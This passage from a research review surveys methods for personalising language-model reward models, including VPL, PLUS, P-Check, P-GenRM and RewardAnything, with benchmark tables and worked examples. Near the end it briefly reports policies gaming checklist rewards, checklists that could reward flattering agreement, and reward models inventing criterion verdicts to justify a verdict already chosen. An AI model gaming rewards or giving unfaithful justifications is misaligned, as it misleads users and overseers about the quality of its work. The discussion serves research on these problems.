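The 1,000 real conversations came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with two models and vote for the better answer. Nobody recorded the voters' reasons, so Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 to guess the criterion from the prompt and the two responses. With these guesses, CARM's accuracy rose only from 77.2% to 78.1%, a difference small enough to be chance. When they also gave GPT-4 the user's choice, accuracy rose to 90.9%. A deployed system would not have that information, and a criterion based on it may simply reveal which response won. Still, the large difference suggests that on real requests the hard part is finding out what the user wants.

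In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) studied how often requests leave this open by having GPT-4o classify 3,580 queries from five datasets used to test language models. It labelled 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective and only 27% as calling for a specific answer (a query could have several labels). For 1,881 queries that three language models agreed needed context, the models wrote follow-up questions with possible answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", the added context might be that the user has hypertension. Most reviewers of a sample of these follow-up questions considered about three-quarters of them important.

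Human evaluators and prompted judges then compared pairs of responses with and without the added context. These comparisons evaluated assistants and did not test a trained reward model. In the simplest test, the responses stayed the same and only the evaluators saw the context. The share of judgments that matched the majority rose by 8 to 11 percentage points among the prompted judges and by 3 to 5 points among people, but none of the human increases was statistically significant. People judged only 100 queries for each pair of models. With context, they also had to mark which of the user's requirements each response met before choosing, and that checklist could have brought their judgments closer together.

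Context also changed the prompted judges' verdicts more than the human ones. Without context, the judges preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 53% to 39%. With it, they preferred GPT-4o by 54% to 46%, although the responses were the same. People preferred Gemini both times, by 49% to 40% without context and 51% to 41% with it. Malaviya and colleagues think the judges explicitly check whether each response meets the stated requirements, which magnifies small differences. If so, a judge can follow the written context closely and still weigh it differently than the person it describes would.

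In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on principles drawn from written feedback by more than 7,000 human annotators, rather than on synthetic criteria. A language model extracted each principle, such as "code readability", marked yes or no for whether the response met it, and had to cite the supporting words. The researchers kept a principle only if every annotator who commented on the response had made a similar point, which cut 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. When three volunteers checked a sample, their majority verdict agreed with the extraction 88.9% of the time. At inference, a user can specify which principle the reward model should apply.

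This makes the source of the criteria more realistic, but most of the principles concern clarity, accuracy and relevance. Nearly every user wants these, so the data are a weaker test than RPR of whether a model will reverse its preference for a different user. Wang and colleagues also built PrincipleBench, a set of 487 comparisons on which three human annotators all agreed. Some comparisons include up to ten earlier turns of conversation, whereas RPR has only single-turn prompts.

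### Rewards for meeting a goal

A user's goal can also enter the reward directly. *A-IPO* (2025) proposes a training method that infers the intention I behind a prompt x and adds a term for how closely the response y resembles it:

r′(x, y, I) = r(x, y, I) + λ × sim(y, I)

Here r is the reward implied by the policy's own probabilities, as in direct preference optimisation, so there is no separate reward model. The weight λ sets how much similarity counts. Because similarity depends on the response, the added term can change a ranking. If B leads A by 0.3 on r, but A has a similarity of 0.8 to the intention and B only 0.5, a λ of 2 adds 0.6 more to A's score than to B's and puts A ahead by 0.3.

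A response can resemble a user's goal, for instance by repeating it, without helping the user reach it. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark for advice from language models, uses a scale that distinguishes resemblance from help. A response scores 0 if it abandons the user's stated goal, 1 if it names the goal without offering anything to act on, 2 if it helps but omits something critical, and 3 if it covers the core of what the user needs. The scale gives no credit for advancing a related or reframed goal. This protects users from answers that change the subject, but a reward based on the scale alone would penalise a response that talks someone out of a dangerous plan. The benchmark scores two other dimensions separately and never averages the three.

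*Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that writes down the user's likely intention and then an answer. A prompted judge scores only the answer, against a list of points specific to that user. The method therefore needs a good list but no record of the user's true intention.

### Whether people can say what they want

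The case for written context assumes that people's descriptions of their preferences match the choices they make. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, tested this assumption with PRISM, a public dataset. Its participants rated the importance of qualities such as factual accuracy and creativity, then rated answers from 21 language models. The analysis covered 1,396 people and 29,347 responses.

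Knowing people's stated priorities did not help predict which answers they would rate higher. A statistical model that ignored who was rating ordered 65.8% of unseen pairs correctly. Four ways of adding the priorities changed accuracy by between −0.23 and +0.02 points, while a better model that still ignored who was rating gained 1.11. One likely reason is that people's priorities were too similar to explain why they chose differently. On average, participants rated the importance of helpfulness at 90 out of 100 and factual accuracy at 89.

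Specific requests were more informative. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more. Adding such feedback improved predictions by 0.13 points. No other personal information had an estimated benefit clearly above zero, and even this estimate was not corrected for the twelve comparisons. An assistant may therefore learn more by asking how long an answer should be than by asking how much the user values concision.

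Chen and colleagues used measures such as word count, formatting and lexical diversity, which are crude stand-ins for qualities like creativity, and didn't test a reward model that reads text. People who prioritised a quality gave higher ratings to the models that other participants considered strong in it, so their stated priorities contained some information that these measures missed. A language model might make better use of such statements, particularly participants' free-text descriptions of what they wanted from an AI, which the study reduced to a similarity score. But people may not apply the persona they describe. *Drift* (2025) gives this as a reason for using PRISM only as a qualitative test of its method.

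In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, PRISM participants returned after two years and compared assistants without knowing which was which. They preferred two models fine-tuned on PRISM ratings to one whose system prompt contained a written description of them. The experiment tested assistants rather than reward models, and the descriptions relied on two-year-old data, but the result suggests that ratings contain information that a short description leaves out.

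Preferences are hard to learn from ratings when each person supplies only a few. Chen and colleagues also used each person's ratings in other conversations to estimate how much that person cared about features such as length. With a median of six conversations per person, the estimates were too noisy to improve predictions, and accuracy fell by 0.02 points.

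## Inferring the user from past choices

People can't fully describe their preferences. Someone may ask an assistant for thorough answers but keep choosing the shorter of two responses, or never think to mention that she dislikes bullet points. Her choices reveal preferences that her profile leaves out, and she doesn't have to write anything.

Methods that learn from behaviour need several comparisons marked as coming from the same person. Developers can often get these because annotators tend to label comparisons in batches. But each person supplies only a few, which was too few for Chen and colleagues' estimates. Researchers have therefore tried to use data from many users to learn how to interpret a new user's few choices.

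### Encoding choices as a vector

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced VPL, a method that turns a user's past comparisons into a list of numbers called a latent vector. A pre-trained language model first converts each prompt and response into numbers. A smaller network, the encoder, then combines the preferred and rejected responses from each comparison and merges the results across all the user's comparisons. It outputs a probability distribution over possible vectors, which should be wide when the choices leave the user's preferences unclear. The reward model scores a new response using the response itself, its prompt and a vector drawn from this distribution.

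The encoder and the reward model train together to maximise

E[log σ(r(x, z, preferred) − r(x, z, rejected))] − KL(q(z | past choices) ‖ p(z))

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry objective, averaged over vectors drawn from the encoder's distribution q. The KL term penalizes q for moving away from a standard distribution p that is the same for everyone, which discourages the encoder from inferring too much from a few choices. Nobody specifies what the vector should record, so it comes to hold whatever information helps the reward model predict choices.

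Comparisons don't fix the scale of the scores, so one user's scores may range over 100 points and another's over 5, which makes it hard to train one policy for both. Poddar and colleagues dealt with this by replacing each score with the average probability that the user would prefer that response to others in the data. This average is a Borda count for a single user and always lies between 0 and 1. Policies trained on the rescaled scores did better in simulated control tasks.

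A system can also use the width of the distribution to choose its questions, by showing the user the pairs for which her answers would most reduce its uncertainty about her vector. In the simulated tasks, this achieved the same performance with half as many questions, but Poddar and colleagues did not try it on language models.

For language, Poddar and colleagues simulated two kinds of user with UltraFeedback, whose responses have separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. One kind always chose the more helpful response and the other the more honest one, and the dataset kept only comparisons on which they disagreed. An ordinary reward model built on GPT-2 chose correctly 49.8% of the time, while VPL did so 74.8% of the time. With four kinds of user, VPL's accuracy was 61.5%, compared with 53.5% for the ordinary model. The past choices came from a fixed pool of 100 comparisons,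 so the encoder could learn what the answers to those particular questions implied about a user. Poddar and colleagues compare this to a survey in which each new user answers two to eight questions, but an assistant that learns from ordinary conversations has no such fixed set of questions.

### Weights on shared features

A simpler representation gives each user a weight on each of a few features that everyone shares:

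r(user, x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_Kφ_K(x, y)

The features φ are scoring functions learned from all users' comparisons, and the weights w are specific to each user. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), which introduced the PReF method, and *LoRe* (2025) both factorise the reward this way.

Suppose answers are scored on two features, brevity and detail. A brief answer scores 1 on brevity and 0 on detail, and a detailed answer scores the reverse. For a user with weights of 0.2 on brevity and 1.0 on detail, the brief answer totals 0.2 and the detailed one 1.0. The brief answer's total is 0.8 lower, so she has a 31% chance of choosing it. A user with the weights swapped has a 69% chance of choosing it.

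A system can find these weights by starting every user with the same values, say 0.6 on each feature, and adjusting them after each choice. At first it gives each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. When she picks the detailed answer, a training step changes each weight by the step size, times the probability the model had given to the other answer, times the difference between the two answers on that feature. With a step size of 0.4, each weight changes by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so one falls to 0.4 and the other rises to 0.8. A second such choice moves them to about 0.24 and 0.96, close to her true weights. Real choices are harder to learn from, because two answers usually differ on several features at once and people are inconsistent.

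The shared features make it possible to learn from only a few choices. A separate reward model for each user would have to learn what counts as detail from that user's choices alone. In the PReF experiments, separate models predicted poorly. With fewer than ten answers from a user, PReF improved on a single shared model by 10–15% on AUC-ROC, a standard measure of how well predictions distinguish two outcomes. However, the weights can only represent tastes that the shared features cover, so if no feature measures humour, the model can't learn that a user wants jokes.

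*PAL* (2024) describes each user as a mixture of prototypes, which are typical sets of preferences learned from the data. The mixture determines the user's "ideal point", and responses closer to that point score higher. In the same two dimensions, a user whose mixture is one-quarter pure preference for brevity and three-quarters pure preference for detail has an ideal point of (0.25, 0.75). Her squared distance is 1.125 from the brief answer at (1, 0) and 0.125 from the detailed one at (0, 1), so she should prefer the detailed answer. But an answer at (0.25, 0.75) would suit her better than either. An ideal point can therefore represent someone who wants a moderate amount of detail, whereas a positive weight on detail always favours more. However, PAL's mixing weights must be positive and sum to one, so it can only place users between the prototypes.

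### Writing a summary of the user

Text-based methods use a user's past choices to write a description like one she might have written herself. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) has a language model reason about why the user made those choices and write a persona from them. The persona becomes part of a prompt that guides an LLM judge. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) evaluated SynthesizeMe on only a quarter of each user's test comparisons because they found its repeated text generation too slow.

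A language model's summary of a user may leave out facts that matter to the reward model. *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training the summariser. Its method, PLUS, trains the summariser and the reward model together, each using the other's output. The summariser, a language model with three billion parameters, writes a short description of a user from their past choices. The reward model, which can be as small as half a billion parameters, uses the description to score two responses to a different prompt. The summariser's reward is the log of the probability that the reward model assigned to the response the user chose.

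In one test, some users prefer to talk about cats and others about dogs. Suppose a user chose an answer about cats, and the summariser writes that she is interested in cat behaviour. If the reward model then scores the cat answer 1.5 points above the other answer, it gives her choice a probability of 82%, and the summary's reward is log 0.82, or about −0.2. Another summary might say she likes short, factual answers. If the cat answer then scores 0.5 points below the other, the probability is 38% and the reward is about −0.97. Reinforcement learning makes summaries like the first more likely. Then the summariser stays fixed while the reward model trains on the new summaries with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, and the cycle repeats.

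Accuracy was highest when both the summariser and the reward model were trained. With two kinds of simulated user, a trained summariser paired with a fixed reward model never exceeded 54%. A trained reward model reached 59.3% using summaries by GPT-4o, a far larger model. The two small models reached 69.4% when trained together. With four kinds of user, the gap was much smaller, with 60.8% for GPT-4o's summaries and 62.5% for two jointly trained models of three billion parameters each.

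Nam and colleagues compared PLUS with several alternatives, each using a reward model with half a billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of choices each predicted correctly.

| Information about the user | Two simulated types | Four simulated types | PRISM | Pets not seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 53.5 | 59.8 | 49.5 |
| None, but the model outputs a distribution of scores | 58.5 | 55.2 | 61.8 | 49.0 |
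| VPL vector | 58.4 | 54.2 | 60.4 | 44.8 |
| Past choices pasted in as text | 59.6 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 72.5 |
| Summary from an untrained summariser | 59.9 | 56.9 | 61.3 | 85.8 |
| PLUS summary | 69.4 | 62.1 | 62.9 | 93.7 |
| True or self-stated preferences | 69.1 | 70.6 | 62.6 | 100 |

With two types of user, PLUS did as well as a model that received each user's true preference. With four, it achieved about half of the possible improvement. The last column shows results for models trained only on users who liked cats or dogs, then tested on users who preferred rabbits or birds. VPL did no better than chance, which suggests that its vectors captured only a preference for cats or dogs. The trained summariser scored 8 points higher than the untrained one, but each score had a margin of error of about 10 points. Most of the advantage over VPL on new topics may therefore come from describing users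 in words rather than from training the summariser, since any language model can write "prefers rabbits".

The gains on PRISM's real participants were much smaller. Nam and colleagues used five conversations to predict choices in a sixth, and PLUS was only 1.1 points more accurate than the best model given no information about the user. Participants' own ratings of what mattered to them were about as useful as the PLUS summaries. Chen and colleagues found no benefit from such ratings, but their statistical model didn't take text as input. Nam and colleagues say that PLUS, VPL and pasted choices all performed poorly for people who were not in the training data.

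A prompted judge can also use the summaries. For new PRISM users, the summaries raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 65.9% to 72.1%, but GPT-4.1 scored 74.4% with or without them. A stronger judge may already be able to make most of the predictions that a short summary allows, even without seeing one.

PLUS doesn't need explicit comparisons, which people rarely make in everyday use. When the summariser was given only the responses users had chosen, formatted as past conversations, accuracy with two types of user fell by one point, to 68.3%. But a real chat history also contains answers the user disliked and never complained about.

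### Learning how to adapt

In the worked example with brevity and detail, two choices were enough because the starting weights and the step size were convenient. Meta Reward Modeling, a method from Cai and colleagues, learns good starting weights through training. It uses the same weighted sum of shared features, with only two features. For each user in the training data, the method sets aside a tenth of the choices, uses them to take one step from the common starting weights, and measures the error on the remaining choices. It then adjusts the starting weights and the features to reduce the error after such a step. Users with large errors count for more in this adjustment, so that training doesn't favour people with common tastes. For a new user, the method only needs to take one such step from the learned starting weights.

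In-context methods adapt without changing any parameters. Group Preference Optimization (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2024) trains a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict a new preference from numerical representations of earlier ones. After training on many groups of people, the transformer predicts a new group's preferences from a few examples given as input.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) argues that adapting a reward model to a user through examples of past choices has a built-in limit when the examples record only which response won. The paper studies a one-layer transformer that averages the user's past choices, each multiplied by the difference between the two responses' features, and then applies a fixed matrix learned in training. If there is one feature and the responses always differ on it by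 1, the average for a user with weight θ approaches tanh(θ/2) as choices accumulate. This is 0.46 for a weight of 1 and 0.96 for a weight of 4, so quadrupling the weight only roughly doubles the average. If the matrix, here a single number, is right for the first user, the model estimates the second user's weight at 2.1 and predicts her choices with 89% confidence instead of 98%. With several features, the distortion can also change their relative weights, and therefore how the model ranks responses.

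Sun and colleagues prove that a transformer with one layer and one trainable matrix can't adapt to unseen people from binary choices alone, even with unlimited data, because it can't undo the curve in tanh. They conclude that such adaptation is "fundamentally impossible", but under the same Bradley-Terry assumptions, ordinary logistic regression would recover a person's preference weights from unlimited choices that vary on every feature. Their remedy may still help when choices are few. They add the time people take to decide, since people tend to choose faster when their preference is strong, and report better adaptation on both synthetic data and records of human decisions. With long responses, though, people would spend much of that time reading.

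A more basic problem with in-context adaptation is that large pre-trained models may largely ignore which response the user chose. *Using Context Is Not Enough* trained reward models with four of the user's past comparisons in the input. On the two simulated types, one model reached 97% accuracy on its training data but only 53% on new prompts. In the label-swapping test mentioned earlier, the models changed their predictions only 14% of the time on average. Telling the models to pay attention to the labels did not reliably help. They seem to have learned shortcuts from the text of the examples.

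The paper's own method, P-TTT, writes each past choice into a small part of the model's parameters:

W_new = W_old + ηv(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

Here k⁺ and k⁻ are the model's internal representations of the preferred and rejected responses, v is a direction associated with high scores, and η is the step size. A later response scores higher if it resembles k⁺ and lower if it resembles k⁻. Reversing a label swaps k⁺ and k⁻, which reverses the update, so the labels are very likely to affect later scores. The method's predictions changed 78% of the time in the label-swapping test, and its accuracy on new prompts was 75%. It was also faster than pasting in the examples, because the model doesn't have to reprocess them for every response it scores.

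### Results for new users

Scores for the same method vary widely between papers. On two types of simulated user, VPL scored 74.8% in its own paper, 58.4% when Nam and colleagues tested it, and 50.2% in *Using Context Is Not Enough*. PLUS scored 69.4% in its own paper and 51.8% in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, which used the original code and tuned each method. The base models and data differed. A model with no information about the user scored 58% in the tests by Nam and colleagues and 50% in the other two papers, so the papers can't all have used the same comparisons. Still, when two types of user always disagree, a single past choice should in principle be enough to identify the type, so a method that stays near 50% is failing to use the information it has.

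Cai and colleagues ran a broader test with real people. They held out half the users in PRISM and half of a group of 40 annotators who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. For adaptation, they used about three conversations from each held-out PRISM user and 50 comparisons from each held-out Reddit annotator. The table shows accuracy on these users' other choices.

| Method | PRISM (%) | Reddit summaries (%) |
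|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 64.2 | 67.8 |
| Group Preference Optimization | 64.2 | 68.0 |
| VPL | 64.0 | 67.7 |
| PAL | 61.4 | 65.9 |
| LoRe | 63.1 | 68.6 |
| SynthesizeMe (fine-tuned) | 64.5 | 68.0 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9 | 69.0 |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer base model | 65.2 | 69.6 |

On PRISM, most methods did no better than a non-personal model, which ignores the user, and PAL and LoRe did worse. Meta Reward Modeling improved on the non-personal model by 0.7 points when both used the same base model. Fitting its weights to a few choices from scratch, rather than from a learned starting point, lowered its accuracy to 63.1%, which was worse than not personalising. LoRe did better than the non-personal model on the Reddit data, where users had supplied many more choices.

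Average accuracy can also hide poor results for some users. For the 10% of new PRISM users on whom Meta Reward Modeling did worst, it was right only 38% of the time. Some of these users are in the bottom 10% by chance, because each user has only a few test comparisons. The method puts extra emphasis on difficult users, but this raised accuracy for them by less than one percentage point.

Simulated users show a similar problem. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) compared methods on PersonalLLM, a dataset that creates users by mixing the scores of ten existing reward models in different proportions. In the most diverse setting, PReF predicted 94.4% of choices for users in its training data but 81.1% for new ones. A non-personal model scored 90.5% on the new users, beating PReF, VPL, PAL and LoRe. Only the paper's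 own factorised model did better, at 95.1%. Even these "very diverse" users evidently agreed on most comparisons, so personalisation could raise accuracy only slightly but could lower it a lot.

### Preferences that change

All these methods treat a person's preferences as fixed. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation of their own method, and add that most existing benchmarks record preferences at a single point in time, so researchers have little data for testing methods that account for changing preferences.

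The error can be large. Suppose someone chose brief answers 20 times while she was learning to program, then detailed answers five times after she became proficient. A model that counts every choice equally estimates that she prefers brief answers 80% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.4 points in favour of brief answers. It will probably predict her next choice incorrectly. Using only her five latest choices would fix this, but the results on PRISM suggest that a handful of choices is too few to estimate most people's preferences.

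A user's preferences may also seem to change because the situation is different. The same programmer might want a one-line answer during an outage and a long explanation at the weekend. A longer history would only improve the estimate of her average preference, which suits neither occasion. Past choices are better evidence of lasting tastes, such as a dislike of bullet points, than of what someone needs from the current request. A stated goal is more informative about that need.

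### What people can inspect

Developers can't check a latent vector the way they can check a written profile. When Poddar and colleagues plotted their vectors, the two types of simulated user formed separate clusters, but they could label the clusters only because they had created the types. With real users, a developer can't easily tell whether a vector reflects a preference for detail or a guess about the user's age or religion.

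A list of weights looks easier to read, but the learned features have no names and aren't unique. If b is brevity and d is detail, then

0.2b + 1.0d = 0.6(b + d) + 0.4(d − b)

A model that learned the features b and d would record this user's weights as 0.2 and 1.0. A model that learned b + d and d − b would record 0.6 and 0.4, and both would give every response the same score. The weights therefore can't be interpreted until someone works out what the features measure, and retraining may change the features.

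PLUS summaries are in plain English, and Nam and colleagues suggest letting users read and correct them. But training rewards a summary for helping the reward model predict the user's choices, whether or not it describes the user accurately. The summaries can also be too vague to check. One written for a PRISM participant begins, "Preferences lean towards a balanced response between detail and brevity." That would fit almost anyone, so the participant would have little to correct.

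## Turning context into explicit criteria

Some methods translate the context into written criteria for the request before they score any answers. A summary such as "likes a balance of brevity and detail" doesn't specify what a reward model should look for in an answer about a rock band. For a fan who likes specifics, the criteria might be that the answer gives several distinct facts and explains the band's influence.

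Users and developers can correct these criteria, as they can a written profile. If a user finds that an assistant marks answers down for lacking statistics, she can say she never wanted them, and the developer can delete that criterion without collecting new comparisons or retraining the reward model.

In *P-Check*, Seo and Lee (2026) tested whether criteria help prompted judges more than a description of the user does. For 100 PRISM participants, GPT-4o wrote a checklist that justified the response the person had chosen, and people verified it. The checklist made judges clearly better at predicting the same person's choices between other responses to the same request, while a description of the person barely helped. But the checklists came from choices the person had already made on that request, which a deployed system wouldn't have. Judges struggled to identify the right criteria from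 the person's history alone, doing about as well as chance at telling the right checklist from one that justified the rejected response.

### Applying any stated principle

When a developer already knows the criterion, the reward model only has to apply it. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a generative reward model that does this. The model takes a principle in plain English, a prompt and several responses, writes out its reasoning, then scores and ranks all the responses.

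The researchers wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, and used 150 for training. Language models wrote responses to each prompt, and four leading models judged how well each response followed the principle. An algorithm then looked for the longest ranking in which enough judges, such as three of the four, agreed on the order of every pair. This gave about 4,000 training examples, equivalent to 173,000 comparisons.

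Yu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, on these examples. The model wrote several evaluations of each example, and training made those closest to the agreed scores and ranking more likely. Training penalized larger errors more, so if three responses deserve scores of 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two is worse than swapping the last two.

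The researchers used the other 50 principles in RABench, a test with new prompts and responses from ten models. The four judges again ranked the responses, and the researchers kept only the 1,002 rankings that two human checkers both accepted.

| Model | Pairs ranked correctly on RABench (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (prompted judge) | 82.5 |
| RewardAnything | 81.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (prompted judge) | 80.7 |
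| Gemini 2.5 Pro (prompted judge) | 72.8 |
| FsfairX (best scalar model tested) | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 71.3 |
| RewardAnything trained and tested without principles | 67.4 |

RewardAnything nearly matched GPT-4.1 on principles it had never seen. However, the table's three other prompted judges from outside Qwen also helped set the correct rankings, which may have inflated their scores, and RewardAnything had trained on rankings made in a similar way.

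The last row shows that the principles matter, but the test has a weakness, because a model that never saw a principle was still right about two-thirds of the time. On the RPR data, a model that ignores the context is right only 50% of the time. All ten models were trying to follow the principle, so the more capable ones probably wrote better responses under almost any principle.

The training method made a large difference. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data gave 62.3% accuracy, which was worse than no training. Skipping the written reasoning at inference cut accuracy to 73.9%.

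A principle can also counter a known bias toward longer, better formatted answers. RM-Bench, another test of reward models, includes hard cases in which the wrong answer is longer and better formatted than the right one. With a principle that put factual accuracy above style and length, RewardAnything chose correctly in 84.4% of these cases, compared with 74.4% for the untrained Qwen3-8B.

To show that developers can set a new standard without new preference data, Yu and colleagues trained an assistant on 2,000 prompts with a single safety principle. The principle called for gentle refusals that offer alternatives, and for fewer refusals of harmless requests. This assistant refused slightly fewer harmless requests than one trained with a standard reward model, and more of its refusals offered alternatives.

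### A checklist for each user and request

P-Check writes new criteria for each combination of user and request, whereas a developer's principle applies to everyone. A language model first summarises the user's past choices. A generator with three billion parameters then turns the summary and the request into a checklist, and labels each item essential, important or optional. A prompted judge scores a response from 1 to 10 on each item. The reward is the weighted sum of these scores, with weights of 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones.

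To train the generator, Seo and Lee had GPT-4o-mini write criteria that a user's chosen response met and the rejected one failed. Many such criteria would describe any good answer. To find the ones that were specific to the user, the researchers generated extra responses for three people with very different tastes. They then measured how much closer the unwanted responses came to the chosen one when they removed a criterion:

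saliency = (unwanted score / chosen score, without the criterion) − (unwanted score / chosen score, with it)

Suppose the chosen response scores 9 for specific facts and 8 for clarity, while the unwanted responses average 3 and 8. With both criteria, the ratio of unwanted to chosen scores is 11/17, or 0.65. Removing specific facts raises the ratio to 8/8, an increase of 0.35, which is that criterion's saliency. Removing clarity lowers the ratio to 3/9, so clarity's saliency is negative and the method sets it to zero. The chosen response is no clearer than the unwanted ones are on average, so clarity doesn't help identify this user's taste. The generator learns to predict labels based on these saliency values.

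Seo and Lee tested P-Check on a version of PRISM limited to requests on which general-purpose judges tended to disagree. P-Check raised an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 judge's accuracy in predicting new users' choices from 52.8% to 65.1%. A SynthesizeMe persona raised it only to 55.2%. Training a model to write a free-form rationale from the same user information gave 55.5%, so the checklist format and its weights seem to matter. Without the saliency scores, P-Check's accuracy fell to 60.0%, and without the responses for other people it fell to 63.5%.

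Using a stronger judge with P-Check didn't help much. GPT-4o scored 64.8% on PRISM, about the same as the small Llama judge, which suggests that the checklists were limiting accuracy.

Although the generator was trained only on PRISM users, it also improved the Llama judge's accuracy on two other datasets, from 53.6% to 61.6% on Chatbot Arena and from 55.5% to 75.5% on BESPOKE, a benchmark that includes users' search histories. The BESPOKE labels come from averaging people's ratings of separate aspects of each response. P-Check computes its reward in much the same way, which may partly explain the larger gain on BESPOKE.

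### Borrowing from similar users

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, trained a single generative reward model that takes three of a user's past choices and any stated preferences, writes a persona for the current situation, derives weighted criteria and scores the responses. When one PRISM participant asked for music recommendations, the rubric gave 20 of its 100 points to creativity and variety. When the same person asked whether people are responsible for immoral actions, the rubric no longer included those criteria and gave 15 points to philosophical engagement.

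The model first learned from example evaluations by OpenAI's o3. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for scoring the chosen response higher, with a smaller reward when a prompted judge found that its evaluation covered the user's stated preferences. A last round of training added progressively harder comparisons. Stated preferences guide the training, but the trained model can work without them.

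Inferring a rubric from three choices is unreliable, so P-GenRM can write several rubrics for the same user and average the scores. It can also borrow from other people. It sorts users into 50 groups by their inferred preferences and scores the response again using the histories of the most similar users in the same group:

final score = average score from the user's own rubrics + average score from similar users' rubrics

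| Eight-billion-parameter reward model | Chatbot Arena (%) | PRISM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no personalisation | 67.2 | 63.3 |
| Fine-tuned with SynthesizeMe | 69.8 | 62.8 |
| P-GenRM, one rubric | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| 16 rubrics from the user | 73.9 | 66.7 |
| 32 rubrics from the user | 75.6 | 67.7 |
| 16 from the user, 8 from similar users | 75.9 | 68.1 |
| 16 from the user, 16 from similar users | 72.6 | 64.6 |
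| 8 from similar users only | 66.9 | 57.7 |

With one rubric, P-GenRM beat the non-personal model by 2 points on PRISM and 5 on Chatbot Arena. Drawing on eight similar users helped about as much as adding 16 rubrics from the user's own history, so it mainly saves computation. Drawing on 16 similar users cancelled the benefit, presumably because the additional users were less similar.

Both rewards used in the reinforcement learning improved accuracy. Before the last round of training, accuracy on Chatbot Arena was 71.1% with both rewards, 70.2% without the reward for covering stated preferences and 69.1% without the reward for choosing correctly. The amount of history had a larger effect. Accuracy was 59.8% with one past choice, 64.6% with two and 72.7% with three, but a fourth did not raise it further.

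### One request from profile to score

Seo and Lee give an example in which P-Check fails. According to the summary of the user's history, the user strongly prefers direct, factual answers. The user asks, "Do you think animals go to heaven or hell?" and chooses a warm reply saying that animals go to a happy place over one saying that an AI has no religious beliefs and that views vary. P-Check produced these criteria and scores, and its usual weights give the totals in the last row.

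| Criterion | Weight | Chosen reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that there is no scientific consensus | 1.0 | 2 | 8 |
| Explains the lack of scientific evidence | 1.0 | 4 | 6 |
| Recognises the diversity of beliefs | 0.7 | 1 | 4 |
| Keeps a respectful, neutral tone | 0.3 | 3 | 7 |
| Has a clear, logical structure | 0.3 | 2 | 3 |
| Invites the user to reflect | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | 8.5 | 20.1 |

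The problem may have started with the profile. Seo and Lee say that this user typically wants facts when discussing social issues. If the summary records that as a general preference, the mistake carries through every later stage.

The generator then turned a preference for facts into a requirement for scientific evidence about the afterlife. Seo and Lee blame these criteria for the failure, but the rejected reply would still lead by 6.1 to 2.5 without the first two rows.

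Different weights wouldn't have helped either, because the rejected reply scored at least as high on every criterion. Weights matter when criteria favour different responses, and a model can get them wrong too. According to P-GenRM's written analysis of the question about immoral actions, this user cares more about values on ethical topics. Yet the rubric gives values and tone only 5 points, compared with 10 for values in the music rubric.

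Some of the judge's scores also look wrong. The chosen reply got 1 out of 10 for recognising different beliefs, although it included a statement that everyone has a right to their own.

Using similar users could add a further error in P-GenRM, because their average score counts as much as the user's own. If the user's rubrics give response A 7 and response B 6, but the similar users' rubrics give A 5 and B 6.5, B wins by 12.5 to 12.

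Finally, a policy may learn to satisfy the criteria without helping the user. In early experiments with non-personalised checklists, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) found that trained models sometimes wrote an overview of the response instead of the response. It addressed this by adding criteria that apply to every request. Personalised checklists could also reward agreement if their criteria are inferred from someone who likes to be agreed with.

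### Whether verdicts follow the criteria

A reward model's list of criteria and scores may not explain its verdict, because the model could pick the winner first and fill in the list to match. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* studies this problem in generative reward models that have no information about the user. These models write criteria for a pair of responses, decide which response each criterion favours or declare a tie, and then state a final preference. If training rewards only the final preference, a model can choose the longer response and is not penalised for inventing verdicts to support it.

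The paper's method, STEP-GRM, discourages this with a separate model, the single-criterion probe. The probe receives the request, both responses and one criterion, but not the other criteria or the reward model's preference. Suppose the reward model prefers response A and marks all four of its criteria as favouring A. If the probe finds that two favour A, one favours B and one is a tie, the reward model receives half of the available reward for its verdicts. Reference rubrics are also used to train the model on which criteria to write. The probe and the reference rubrics are needed only during training.

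The researchers tested versions of the model on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which human annotators explained their preferences in writing.

| Training | Correct final preference (%) | Criteria match the human feedback (%) | Correct verdicts on matching criteria (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating example evaluations | 72.8 | 30.2 | 58.6 |
| Then rewarding only the final preference | 74.9 | 27.4 | 54.3 |
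| STEP-GRM without the probe's reward | 75.6 | 32.5 | 56.5 |
| STEP-GRM | 76.7 | 35.3 | 65.8 |

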